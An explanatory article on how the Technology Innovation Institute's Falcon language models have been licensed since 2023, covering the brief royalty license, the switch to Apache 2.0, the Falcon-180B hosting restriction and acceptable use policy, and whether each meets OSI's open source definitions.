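# The licenses and acceptable use policies of the Falcon language models

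## What a model license does and what open source requires

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute in Abu Dhabi, develops Falcon, a family of large language models, which are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and can then write their own. TII is part of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council, according to TII's *Who We Are* page. It dates from May 2020 and receives its funding from the government, according to Wikipedia's *Technology Innovation Institute*. TII released Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B in May 2023 and the much larger Falcon-180B that September. Its *Falcon Models* page now lists more than a dozen models, including Falcon 2, Falcon 3, Falcon-H1 and two for Arabic. In October 2026 TII added Falcon-Emirati, a model for the Emirati dialect (Alsuwaidi, *Falcon-Emirati*, 2026).

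TII lets people download Falcon models and describes them as open source. The license determines what people may do with a downloaded copy, and TII has used several licenses since 2023 whose terms differ a good deal.

### Weights and licenses

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definitions of open source, describes them as learned parameters that overlay the model's architecture to produce an output from a given input. Falcon-40B has about 40 billion of them. With the weights, some code and enough computing power, a person can run the model, train it further on new data (fine-tuning) or build it into a product. They can also host it, letting other people send it requests over the internet, usually for a fee.

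A company that keeps its weights private and offers the model only through an online service can cut off a customer who breaks its rules. A developer that publishes its weights can't do this, because the copies are on other people's machines, so it has to rely on the license. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) describes a license as a contract in which the owner of intellectual property lets someone else use it, within limits that may concern territory, time, payment or conduct. An owner who discovers a violation can sue for breach of contract or for infringement of the underlying rights. But violations are hard to discover, and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes the tools for tracking whether users follow a model's license as "severely lacking".

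It is also unclear whether a model license can rest on copyright, which protects works of authorship, because weights come out of an automated process. The Open Source Initiative's FAQ for *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* takes no position on whether anyone can hold copyright in weights and expects the law to become clearer over time. If courts decided that nobody can, the licensor would have to rely mainly on contract. A contract claim works against someone who accepted the terms, but probably not against a stranger who got the file from a third party. A business that wants to build on Falcon would be unwise to count on avoiding the license this way.

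### Apache 2.0

Apache 2.0 is a standard software license from 2004, and TII moved Falcon-40B to it within days of the first release. *Apache License 2.0* (2004), copied in SPDX's public license catalogue, contains two grants of rights.

Section 2 of Apache 2.0 grants every user a copyright license to reproduce the work, prepare derivative works, display and perform it publicly, sublicense it and distribute it. The grant is worldwide, perpetual and free of charge, and no clause limits the purpose, so it covers commercial use, military use and hosting. It is also irrevocable, so people who hold a model under Apache 2.0 keep their rights even if the developer puts new terms on its next one.

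Under Section 3, each contributor licenses the patents that its own contribution would necessarily infringe, so a developer cannot give a model away and then sue users over a patented method inside it. A user who sues anyone for patent infringement over the work loses this patent license on the day the suit is filed. The suit does not end the user's copyright license.

Apache 2.0 has few conditions. Suppose a medical software company downloads a model under this license, fine-tunes it on its own records and sells copies of the result. It must give buyers a copy of the license, mark the files it changed and keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices. If the original came with a NOTICE file, the company must pass on the attributions in that too. It owes no fee and doesn't have to release its training records. It may use the original developer's trademarks only as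 is customary for describing where the model came from, and it gets no warranty. A company that hosts the model and gives users only its answers has even less to do, because these conditions apply to distributing copies.

Section 4 of Apache 2.0 lets users put additional or different terms on their modifications, or on a derivative work as a whole, as long as they meet the Apache conditions for the original. The medical software company can therefore sell its fine-tuned model under a proprietary license. Unlike Apache 2.0, copyleft licenses such as the GNU General Public License require anyone who distributes software that reuses the licensed code to do so on the original terms.

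### The Open Source Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) approves Apache 2.0 and other licenses by checking them against ten criteria. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (OSI, 2006) lists the criteria and gives a rationale for each. Four of the criteria matter most for Falcon.

Under criterion 1, free redistribution, a license may not restrict anyone from selling or giving away the software as part of a larger collection, or require a royalty on such sales. A clause that claims a percentage of a seller's earnings from a product containing the model fails this criterion. TII's first Falcon license had a royalty clause.

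Under criterion 3, the license must allow modifications and derived works, and must allow people to distribute them on the same terms as the original. Copyleft and permissive licenses both pass, because a license must allow distribution on the same terms but need not require it. The high-risk version of the ImpACT licenses, which the Allen Institute for AI wrote for its own models and datasets, fails. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* that it does not permit any derivatives.

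Criterion 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups. Meta's license for Llama 2 imposes extra licensing requirements once monthly active users exceed 700 million, which in effect puts a handful of very large companies on different terms from everybody else. OSI adds that a license may remind users to obey export law but may not write the restriction into its own terms. By the same reasoning, a license that makes obeying the law a condition of the permission goes too far, even though users must obey the law anyway. Someone who breaks an export rule normally faces penalties from the state, but under such a clause they could also lose the right to use the software.

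Criterion 6 forbids discrimination against fields of endeavor, and OSI gives bans on business use and on genetic research as examples. The AI Pubs license fails this criterion because it permits only research use. The criterion covers any specific field and has no exception for harmful ones, so a license that bans building weapons would also fail, even though OSI says its main aim was to stop licenses from excluding commercial users.

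### The Open Source AI Definition

Nearly all of the Open Source Definition concerns license terms, but Criterion 2 also requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. For ordinary software, this is the code that programmers write. According to OSI, nobody had a clear answer about what that form is for a language model, and in 2024 the organization published a separate Open Source AI Definition to provide one.

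The AI definition starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. It then lists what a developer has to publish so that people can exercise them:

- the parameters, including the weights, on terms that OSI approves;
- the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system, under an OSI-approved license;
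- "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

To meet the data information requirement, a developer must describe all the training data it used, including data it cannot share, and say where to get any that is public or for sale. It does not have to release the data itself. OSI chose this requirement because it wanted open source AI to be possible in fields such as medicine, where the law often prevents developers from sharing records. Some people in the open source community argue that only full access to the training data makes a system reproducible and transparent. OSI replies that requiring full access would confine open source AI to a tiny niche.

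So a model's license can meet the Open Source Definition without the model being Open Source AI. This happens, for example, when a developer posts weights under Apache 2.0 but keeps its data and training code secret. BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research project, has the opposite problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives it as an example of a model whose weights, data and code can all be downloaded, but whose license restricts use.

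While OSI was drafting its AI definition, volunteers tested it on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. OSI wrote that BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably pass if their developers changed the legal terms. This is weak evidence about Falcon, because OSI does not specify which release the volunteers examined and calls the results a learning exercise, not a certification. OSI will not issue a certificate later either, since it reviews only legal documents. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* notes that checking compliance with the definition requires examining individual systems as well as their licenses.

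### Behavioral use restrictions

A behavioral use restriction is a license term that limits what a user may do with a model, as opposed to how the user may copy, change or sell it. BLOOM's license, for example, forbids using the model to break the law, to spread verifiably false information or to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Some developers write these restrictions into the license. Others put them in a separate acceptable use policy that the license requires users to follow, as TII has done since Falcon-180B.

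Such terms go back to a 2018 proposal for Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. Contractor and colleagues, several of whom belonged to the RAIL initiative, argued for these licenses at length in 2020. Companies and institutes had written dozens of ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody could enforce them, and legislation was slow. A developer worried about misuse could withhold a model, as OpenAI did when it at first released only a much smaller version of its text generator GPT-2. Contractor and colleagues wanted a less drastic option, in which the developer shares the model and makes acceptable conduct a legal condition of using it. They acknowledged that this only works if the developer is prepared to go to court or arbitration.

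One branch of the family is called OpenRAIL. Its licenses permit unlimited use, modification and distribution apart from the behavioral restrictions, which everyone who passes the model on must include, much as with copyleft terms. OpenRAIL licenses are not open source in OSI's sense, because a list of forbidden uses conflicts with criterion 6 however generous the rest of the license is. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) treats acceptable use policies and open source licenses as fundamentally incompatible for this reason. Yet the same paper counts the Falcon 2 license, which resembles Apache 2.0, among the permissive open source licenses in its survey of 500 leading models, even though TII's *Falcon Terms and Conditions* for that model includes an acceptable use policy among its defined terms.

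RAIL licenses spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues found that their share of licensed models on Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish models, rose from 1 percent in September 2022 to 24 percent, or 41,700 models, in January 2024. Much of the growth came from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, and models derived from it. By May 2025 the share had fallen to 12.1 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for open source licenses. Because the site had grown, the lower share still amounted to nearly 80,000 models, though the two counts may define the category slightly differently.

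### How far open weights fall short

An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, whatever the license allows and whether or not the developer publishes data and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most of the models people call open source are more accurately open-weight. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that OSI requires.

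Mozilla prints the ten criteria of the Open Source Definition beside that finding, which is confusing because none of them mentions training data. The training data requirement comes from the Open Source AI Definition, and the finding has no bearing on whether the sixteen licenses are open source. The results for licenses are better. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), says that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an OSI-approved license, but adds that this does not make them Open Source AI.

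Some developers outside these sixteen prominent releases do publish everything. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code for a national model. In September 2026 IFM, another institute in Abu Dhabi, released six models with their training data and code, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026).

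## Falcon-40B: from a 10 percent royalty to Apache 2.0 in May 2023

On May 25, 2023, TII announced that Falcon-40B was open source for research and commercial use. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023) and Business Wire's *UAE's Technology Innovation Institute Launches Open-Source "Falcon 40B" Large Language Model* (2023) reported this that day. The official text, which the Abu Dhabi Media Office published, does not mention royalties. In it, TII contrasts Falcon with most other language models of the time, whose developers allowed only non-commercial use. TII also invites researchers and small businesses to propose projects, and offers computing power for the best ones.

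On the same day, TII added a file called LICENSE.txt to Falcon-7B's Hugging Face page, according to the page's log of changes (TII, *Commit History*, 2023). The file contained the royalty license, which was the first license for Falcon-40B, Falcon-7B, the instruction-following versions of both, and two models called Falcon-RW. It required businesses to ask TII for permission and, if they earned enough, to pay TII a share of their revenue. The first payment would have been due about a year after TII granted permission, but TII switched to Apache 2.0 on May 31, so probably nobody ever paid one.

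### The royalty

TII (2023) based the royalty license on the text of Apache 2.0 and added Section 8, on commercial use. Anyone who wanted to use Falcon or a derivative work commercially had to apply to TII in writing. The license defines commercial use as use that brings in "revenue directly attributable to the use of the Work". For a new use case, a reasonable expectation of such revenue is enough, so a startup had to apply before its first sale. A law firm that ran Falcon on its own computers to summarize case files probably didn't have to apply, because its clients pay for legal advice.

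The license set no criteria for granting commercial permission and no deadline for an answer, and TII was free to refuse. In another section, TII promised not to unreasonably withhold or delay approval of a reworded credit line, but it made no such promise about commercial permission.

A successful applicant received permission and a royalty rate, which was 10 percent unless TII specified another figure. On each anniversary of the permission, the applicant had to report all revenue attributable to Falcon over the previous twelve months. If the total was above $1 million, the applicant had 30 days to pay the royalty on the excess.

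Suppose a company sells a customer service chatbot built on Falcon-40B and takes in $3 million in a year. It owes nothing on the first $1 million and 10 percent of the other $2 million, which is $200,000, or 6.7 percent of its revenue. Because the royalty is based on revenue rather than profit, a company that had spent $2.9 million on staff and computers would go from a $100,000 profit to a $100,000 loss. A company with $900,000 in revenue would owe nothing, but it would still need TII's permission to start and have to send TII a report every year.

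The license is harder to apply to a software company that adds a Falcon assistant to an accounting program it already sells. Whether the company needs permission depends on revenue *directly* attributable to Falcon, but once it has permission, its yearly report must also include revenue attributable *indirectly*. The company would arguably have to count subscriptions that the assistant had only helped to sell, and TII gave no method for estimating that share. The company also could not divide the revenue among subsidiaries to keep each one below $1 million, because the license treats businesses under common control as a single legal entity.

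TII's own summary made the terms sound milder. On Falcon-7B's model page, whose old wording survives in *Update license info to Apache 2.0*, TII told commercial users that they were exempt from royalties below $1 million a year and should otherwise "enter in a commercial agreement with TII". Section 8 required even small businesses to apply for permission, but they could easily have read the summary to mean that they didn't need to contact TII. DeepLearning.AI's article *Falcon Ascends* likewise describes a 10 percent "authorization fee" for applications that earned more than $1 million and omits the permission requirement for smaller sellers.

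### Derivative works, source and credit

TII also widened the definition of a derivative work. In Apache 2.0, the term covers works based on the original, such as a fine-tuned model. The royalty license added any machine learning model trained on outputs from Falcon or from another derivative work.

If a company had trained a small model on 50,000 sample questions and answers written by Falcon-40B, it would have needed TII's permission to sell that model and would have owed royalties on revenue above the threshold, even though the model contained none of Falcon's weights. If a second company had then trained a model on the small model's answers, that model would also have been a derivative work, as would any later model trained the same way. TII would probably have had trouble enforcing this against someone who found Falcon's output on the web and had never accepted the license.

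Other licensors have tried similar clauses. In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a participant quotes a draft license covering models made from another model's output to replicate or approximate that model. TII's clause applied regardless of purpose, so even a spam filter trained on sample emails that Falcon generated would have been a derivative work.

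Users without commercial permission also had copyleft duties. They had to distribute their modifications and derivative works under the unmodified royalty license and supply the source along with the finished model. TII defined source to include the datasets used for training or fine-tuning. Distribution included making a model available to third parties by any means, so hosting one online was enough. A hospital that fine-tuned Falcon-7B on interviews with patients and offered the result as a free chatbot would have had to let its users download the interviews, which in practice would have prevented it from launching the chatbot.

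TII exempted its own models from the source requirement, but it released text from RefinedWeb, a dataset of filtered web text. *Falcon Ascends* reports that RefinedWeb supplied 820 billion of the 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train Falcon-40B.

Approved commercial users could choose their own terms for derivative works and keep their data private. For a company earning less than $1 million, permission was free and removed the duty to publish, so a small company with valuable data had a good reason to apply, even if it disliked sending TII its accounts.

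The credit requirement applied to everyone. Any public statement about a derivative work had to prominently state that the work "is built using Falcon LLM technology from the Technology Innovation Institute". TII could make reasonable requests about the wording and prominence of the credit. Because the license defined derivative works broadly, the company that trained a small model on Falcon's sample questions would have had to include this statement in its advertising.

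### Whether the royalty license was open source

In the license's introductory note, TII warns that the license is "different to other 'open source' licenses you may have encountered previously" and draws attention to the royalties. The word "other" suggests that TII considered the license open source, though unusual. The May 25 announcement used the term "open source" but did not include this warning.

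The license failed the Open Source Definition on several counts. Criterion 1, free redistribution, forbids royalties, with no exception for a royalty that exempts the first million dollars. It also forbids requiring sellers to get TII's permission, as the license did even for those too small to owe a royalty. Criterion 6 protects business use, which TII could block by rejecting an application. Criterion 7 requires that everyone who receives the software get the same rights without needing a further license, but each new commercial user of Falcon needed a separate grant from TII. The requirement to pass on the same license did not itself conflict with the definition, since copyleft licenses have one too.

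TII charged researchers and hobbyists nothing and offered businesses better terms than developers who allowed no commercial use, but this does not change the result under criteria 1, 6 and 7.

TII still says on its *Falcon 40B* page that it was the first entity in the world to "open source its model for research and commercial purposes". This claim is hard to reconcile with Falcon-7B's model page, where TII compares the model with "comparable open-source models" that other developers had already released, including MPT-7B and RedPajama.

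### The switch to Apache 2.0

Until May 30, Falcon-40B's Hugging Face page had no license tag, the label that shows which license applies. That day a Hugging Face employee, julien-c (2023), proposed the tag "tii-falcon-llm" in *license*, and TII accepted it. The tag itself had no legal effect, but it made the custom license easier to notice.

Falcon-40B's earlier license label lasted one day. On May 31 julien-c replaced it with "apache-2.0", and TII then rewrote the license information on the page, according to TII's *Commit History* (2023) for the model. TII did the same for Falcon-7B and deleted the royalty license from that model's files. In *Ambiguous License*, the user jdpressman pointed out that a model with the Apache tag still came with the old LICENSE.txt, and asked which license applied. TII answered "It's apache-2.0!" and promised to remove the rest of the old license that day.

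TII announced the change in a press release, *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023), and cited only "global demand for inclusive access to AI" as the reason. It did not say who had asked for the change or what they had objected to, and julien-c left the description of the Apache request blank. TII also listed expected benefits, including faster project starts and easier license management. A license that makes a startup wait for written permission before its first sale hinders both.

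At least one public complaint came much later, in a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum titled "Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi pretending to have 'Open Source'". The thread has three replies and was last active on January 22, 2025, when Falcon-40B and Falcon-7B had been under Apache 2.0 for nearly 20 months. It quotes TII's royalty license of May 2023. The accusation in the title fits the announcement of May 25, 2023, but the quoted license is not evidence of any Falcon model's terms in 2025.

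### What users gained, and why they keep it

TII presented the switch as a waiver of royalties, but it also removed other conditions. The chatbot company with $3 million in revenue saves $200,000 a year, and the one with $900,000 no longer has to apply or report. As far as the license is concerned, the hospital can run its chatbot without publishing the interviews. A developer can train a new model on Falcon's answers and advertise it without the credit sentence, and TII has no claim to that model under the license.

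The royalty license already contained nearly the same patent grant as Apache 2.0, although TII's press release lists access to patents among the new license's advantages. Commercial users just no longer have to pay for it. TII also overstated the change on Falcon-7B's model page, where it describes the new license as free of "any royalties or restrictions". Apache 2.0 has a few conditions, though they are easy to meet.

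TII can't take these rights back from people who have a copy, because the copyright license in Apache 2.0 is perpetual and irrevocable. The copyright grant in the royalty license was also perpetual and irrevocable, but it protected businesses less. Earning money from Falcon required a separate permission, which the license didn't guarantee TII would leave in place.

TII could still delete both models from Hugging Face or offer future downloads on other terms. People who already had copies could keep using and selling them, or pass them to others, who would receive the same Apache rights. Users can lose these rights through their own conduct, for example by distributing copies without the license text, but not because TII changes its mind.

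TII has not changed the terms so far. Its *Falcon-7B* page still lists the license as Apache 2.0, as does *tiiuae-falcon-40b*, the Falcon-40B entry in Microsoft Azure's catalog.

After Falcon-180B came out under stricter terms, a Hugging Face user asked in *Falcon 40B license vs 180B* whether it should have inherited the Apache license, assuming that TII had built it from Falcon-40B. Another user replied that it didn't have to, because Apache 2.0 is not a copyleft license.

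## Falcon-180B: the hosting restriction and the first acceptable use policy

In *Falcon 40B license vs 180B*, the user who pointed out that Apache 2.0 is not a copyleft license also gave a better reason why Falcon-180B did not inherit it, which is that TII made both models. An owner needs no license to use its own work, so TII could have put new terms on Falcon-180B even if Falcon-40B had been under a copyleft license. TII also probably did not build the larger model from the smaller one. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) lists separate training figures of 3.5 trillion tokens for Falcon-180B and 1 trillion for Falcon-40B.

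TII released Falcon-180B on September 6, 2023, under the 180B license (TII, 2024). Like the royalty license, it is a modified version of Apache 2.0, but milder. Most businesses can use the model commercially without paying or asking permission. Users don't have to publish their training data, and a model trained on Falcon's answers no longer counts as a derivative work. TII kept the credit sentence and added restrictions on hosting and harmful uses.

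### Hosting use

Section 9 of the 180B license defines hosting use as offering "shared instances or managed services" based on the model to third parties through an inference or fine-tuning API. A shared instance is a running copy of the model to which several customers send requests. An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Customers use an inference API to send prompts and get the model's answers, and a fine-tuning API to send training examples and get a customized version of the model.

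Applications and finished products that use Falcon "in the background" are exempt from the hosting restriction. Anyone who wants to make hosting use of the model must write to TII, supply whatever information it asks for and obtain a separate license. TII set no criteria or deadline for these requests. It also set no price, but it can charge hosts because Section 2 guarantees free use only to people who are not approved hosts.

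This restriction matters more for Falcon-180B than it would for a small model, because few people can run Falcon-180B themselves. TII's model page, *falcon-180B*, recommends at least 400 gigabytes of memory, or about eight A100 data center chips. A small developer would normally pay a host for each request instead.

TII's *Frequently Asked Questions* covers the common cases. A law firm that runs Falcon-180B to summarize its own files needs no permission, whether it owns or leases the computers, because its lawyers are not third parties. A corporate group counts as a single legal entity, so it could probably run one copy for all its subsidiaries.

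A company that sells a customer service chatbot built on Falcon doesn't need permission either, and it owes no royalty, because its customers use a finished product. But if the company also sold programmers direct access to its fine-tuned model, that would probably be hosting use, since the definition includes derivative works.

A cloud firm may rent out machines on which customers install their own copies of Falcon-180B. It is less clear whether the firm may install the model for one hospital, keep it running and provide an API that only the hospital uses. According to the FAQ, the license restricts only shared instances, so this would be allowed. But Section 9 of the license also covers managed services, and this looks like one. TII refers FAQ readers to the full license for comprehensive information, so the firm would be wise to ask TII first.

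A firm that sells API access to a shared copy of Falcon-180B clearly needs a separate license. TII's FAQ describes the forbidden activity as "monetizing" access, but Section 9 does not mention money, so a free API can also count as hosting use.

The hosting restriction worried the developers of Petals, a non-commercial research project that wanted to let people experiment with Falcon-180B from their laptops. The user justheuristic emailed the address in the license to ask for permission, but the messages bounced. The user then asked TII, in a thread titled *The email from the license seems unreachable*, whether Petals' programming interface counted as hosting use. The thread shows no reply from TII.

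Section 4 of the license requires anyone who distributes Falcon-180B or a derivative work to include the hosting restrictions in their own terms. It cites Section 8 for these restrictions, but Section 8 is about trademarks. This is apparently a drafting error, since the license's definition of hosting use correctly cites Section 9. The number may be left over from the royalty license, whose commercial terms were in Section 8. A distributor could argue that Section 8 contains no hosting restrictions to pass on, but this would achieve little because distributors must also give recipients a copy of the whole license, including Section 9.

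### The four prohibitions

TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) is only a few lines long. Users agree not to use Falcon-180B or a derivative work:

- in any way that violates an applicable law or regulation;
- for the purpose of exploiting or harming "minors and/or living beings in any way", or attempting to;
- to generate or spread verifiably false information with the purpose of harming others;
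- to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others".

The ban on illegal use covers minor legal breaches as well as crimes. A shop that sends advertising emails written by Falcon without a legally required unsubscribe link violates TII's policy as well as the law. What the ban covers also depends on where the user is. A journalist who uses Falcon to draft an article criticizing the government breaks the policy in a country that prohibits such criticism, but could write the same article elsewhere without breaking it.

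Taken literally, the ban on using Falcon for the purpose of harming living beings prohibits a pest control company from planning cockroach treatments with it. TII surely didn't intend this, but it wrote no exception. The ban probably also covers developing weapons, which the policy doesn't mention by name.

The ban on false information is narrower, because it applies only when the information is verifiably false and the user intends harm. A seller who invents customer testimonials to make money may not intend to harm anyone. But the testimonials would often be illegal, so the first ban would cover them.

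The ban on disparagement is the hardest to interpret. Suppose a consumer website uses Falcon-180B to turn its test results into a review, which accurately states that a vacuum cleaner came last out of twelve, lost suction within a week and is not worth half its price. The review is not defamatory in most legal systems, because defamation usually requires a false statement. But disparaging something means describing it as having little worth, which an accurate review can do.

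The website has two good replies. First, the policy forbids disparaging "others", which suggests people and perhaps companies, but not products such as vacuum cleaners. Second, the phrase "or otherwise harass" suggests that disparagement counts only when it amounts to harassment, and a single review does not. The website would probably win the argument, but its case would be weaker if the review also called the manufacturer incompetent, because only the second reply would then apply.

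Other developers wrote much longer policies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman's April 2024 Stanford study of 30 developers, counts TII's policy among the "fairly minimal" ones. Stability AI, which also publishes model weights, listed more than 45 prohibited uses. TII did not prohibit uses such as legal, medical or financial advice, as eight of the 30 developers did, or political campaigning, which OpenAI, Anthropic and several others banned. Klyman also described TII's rule on false information as more lenient than the complete bans on misinformation at AI21 Labs and Inflection. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 splits illegal use into lettered items, while TII's policy covers it in a single line.

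These comparisons are now out of date, and Klyman reported that several policies changed significantly even during the study. The comparisons also measure a policy's length better than its strictness. A long list at least shows users what the developer had in mind, while TII's users have to guess how broadly to read "disparage" and "in any way".

### How the policy binds users

Before downloading Falcon-180B from Hugging Face, a user has to log in and agree to both the license and the policy. If TII ever sues for breach of contract, it can point to the user's acceptance.

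Section 5 of the license requires users to follow the policy at all times and to make sure that anyone using the model on their behalf, such as a company's employees or contractors, does too.

The acceptable use policy also bars anyone from using Falcon-180B's output to create other works for a purpose that conflicts with the policy. If a company trains a small model on Falcon-180B's answers, TII claims no royalty and doesn't control the small model's license, but the company may not build the model to harass people.

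Someone who publishes a fine-tuned version of Falcon-180B must write the policy's restrictions into their own license as enforceable terms. Apart from these and the hosting restrictions, they can largely choose their own terms. In this respect the 180B license resembles the OpenRAIL licenses.

Klyman considers strict enforcement nearly impossible when people run a model on their own machines. A policy can still influence behavior, because most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow clear rules without enforcement. That argument is weaker for TII's policy because some of its rules are unclear.

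Under the license, the policy is the latest version on TII's website, and users should monitor the page for changes. TII does not have to notify them, give them time to adapt or explain its reasons. Meta's policy for Llama 3 also gives a web address for the most recent copy.

### Whether TII could end a business by adding a line

Hugging Face users raised this objection soon after the release. wrh00 started the thread *What are the key differences between "Falcon-180B TII license" and Apache 2.0* by asking what had motivated the new license, and the discussion soon turned to whether TII could cancel people's rights by changing the policy. In *Falcon 40B license vs 180B*, a user argued that if TII wanted a successful company's money, it could put the company out of business by adding one line to the policy. This user thought the new license was even worse than the royalty license.

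If a company built a tutoring service on Falcon-180B and TII later added education to the forbidden uses, the company could point out that its copyright license is perpetual and irrevocable. The 180B license also has no general termination clause. It ends only the patent license, on the same condition as in Apache 2.0. TII therefore could not end the company's license just by announcing it.

But TII wouldn't need to. The copyright grant is "subject to the terms and conditions" of the license, which include following the latest acceptable use policy. TII could argue that the grant no longer covers tutoring and sue if the company carried on. Under that reading, the company would keep an irrevocable right to use Falcon-180B for other purposes, but not for tutoring, which is its business.

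The company could reasonably argue that an irrevocable license means little if the owner can remove the rights it grants by editing a web page, and a court might refuse to enforce a one-sided change that defeats the purpose of the contract. The outcome would depend on which country's law applies, which the license does not specify. TII would have more trouble using the policy to bring back royalties, as someone in wrh00's thread suspected it might, because Section 2 makes the model free for everyone except approved hosts. However, it could ban a use and then sell exemptions.

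TII does not appear to have tried anything like this. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) reproduces four versions, dated from September 2023 to December 2024, with identical prohibitions and different model and license names. The three later versions belong to later licenses, so they are not really updates to Falcon-180B's policy, which still carries its original date. The file history on TII's *falcon-180b-license* page also showed no change to the policy in the eleven months after TII added it.

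This record is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't commit TII to anything, and it comes from a period when TII may have had little to gain from a change. The user who called the 180B license worse than the royalty license was probably exaggerating, since a business can at least start using Falcon-180B without asking permission, which the royalty license did not allow. The objection is much stronger as a comparison with Apache 2.0, whose users never have to check a website to see whether their product is still allowed.

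### Tarkowski's critique and TII's unexplained motive

In *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (Open Future, October 2023), Alek Tarkowski argued that the 180B license's use restrictions and hosting clause each make it incompatible with the Open Source Definition, but that they are different problems. Use restrictions are meant to reduce harm, and some people in the open source world accept them as a way to balance sharing against risk. Tarkowski considered the hosting clause more controversial because it limits competition between cloud companies.

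TII's own descriptions blur the distinction between the acceptable use policy and the hosting restriction. Almazrouei and colleagues list Falcon-180B under a "Responsible use license". That name fits the policy but doesn't indicate the hosting restriction, since selling API access to a model is not obviously irresponsible.

Tarkowski also objected to the term "open access", which normally refers to academic publications that anyone can read for free. *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World's Most Powerful Open LLM* (2023), TII's launch statement, called Falcon-180B "open access" and Falcon-40B open source. TII made the same change in the license's introductory note, which warns that the license differs from other "open access" licenses. The royalty license had "open source" there. TII seems to have realized that the new terms were not open source. Dropping "open source" was more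 accurate than keeping it, though "open access" didn't describe the restrictions.

Other descriptions of the license were no more helpful. TII's model page calls it "permissive", while The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023) says commercial use is possible but "very restrictive". TII's description is more accurate for the chatbot company, and The Decoder's is more accurate for a firm that wants to sell API access.

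Tarkowski's most serious suggestion was that the hosting clause could protect Amazon's position against other cloud companies, because it did not seem to bind Amazon. TII trained Falcon-180B on Amazon's cloud computers, and by October 2023 Amazon's cloud service also offered the model. The suggestion is an inference, and Tarkowski acknowledged that there was no public information about the partnership. Amazon may have obtained a separate license, which any host could apply for, or it may not have needed one if its customers were renting machines to run their own copies. Even if the clause did benefit Amazon, that would not show that TII wrote it for this purpose.

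Tarkowski expected the clause to have little effect on researchers and amateurs, because they can run models themselves. This is true of small models, but few amateurs have the 400 gigabytes of suitable memory that Falcon-180B needs. Petals was meant to help people without that much memory.

TII does not appear to have published a reason for the hosting clause. The launch statement doesn't mention hosting, and on its website TII only repeats the rule and invites hosts to seek a separate license. The *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (July 2024) describes the next model's acceptable use policy, which has the same four prohibitions, as promoting the responsible use of AI, but this doesn't explain why hosts need permission.

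The hosting restriction probably had a commercial motive, since without it a cloud company could sell access to Falcon-180B without sharing the proceeds with TII. Hugging Face gave a similar reason for the custom license it put on Text Generation Inference in July 2023. Text Generation Inference is a program for running language models, and TII recommends it for Falcon-180B. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Hugging Face said it had wanted to stop companies with more resources from hosting exact copies of its cloud services. It dropped the license in 2024. The license had brought in no additional business by itself, and the legal uncertainty had made it harder for outsiders to contribute.

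The second problem is less serious for TII, because a finished model depends less on contributions from outside programmers than a program still being developed. But uncertainty can discourage people from using a model, as Petals' unanswered question suggests. TII left the hosting clause out of its next license, released for Falcon 2 in May 2024, though hosts of Falcon-180B still need TII's consent.

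## The TII Falcon License since 2024 and the dispute over the open source label

TII released Falcon 2 11B in May 2024 under a version of the 180B license that omits the hosting section and the duty to pass on the hosting restriction. A cloud company can therefore sell API access to Falcon 2 without asking TII or paying it a fee.

TII kept nearly everything else. Users must still follow the latest version of the acceptable use policy, check TII's website for changes, include the policy's restrictions in the terms of any copy or derivative work they distribute, and include the credit sentence. TII also deleted the introductory note's warning that the license differs from other "open access" licenses, although it still differs from the standard open source licenses.

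TII reused this text for Falcon Mamba 7B in August 2024. In December 2024 it wrote a general version, the TII Falcon License, which covers any "Relevant Model", meaning any AI model that carries a copyright notice in the form given in the license's appendix. TII therefore no longer needs a new license for each release. The credit sentence now refers to "artificial intelligence technology" from TII instead of "Falcon LLM technology", probably because the license can cover models that are not language models.

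The copyright notice matters more than it used to. If TII named the license on a model's page but left out the notice, a user could argue that the license didn't apply. This would rarely help, because the user would then have no clear permission to use the model. The notice also has no version number, unlike those for Falcon 2 and Falcon Mamba, and it refers readers to TII's website for the text. A company that builds on Falcon 3 should save a copy of the December 2024 license, in case TII revises it and they later disagree about which terms came with the download.

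### The license in practice

NVIDIA's *falcon3-7b-instruct* page offers a trial of a Falcon 3 model that NVIDIA has optimized. NVIDIA applies its own service terms and model license, links to TII's license as additional information, and includes the credit sentence with its version's name filled in. TII's license is meant to work this way. Under the 180B license, NVIDIA would probably have needed TII's permission to offer the service.

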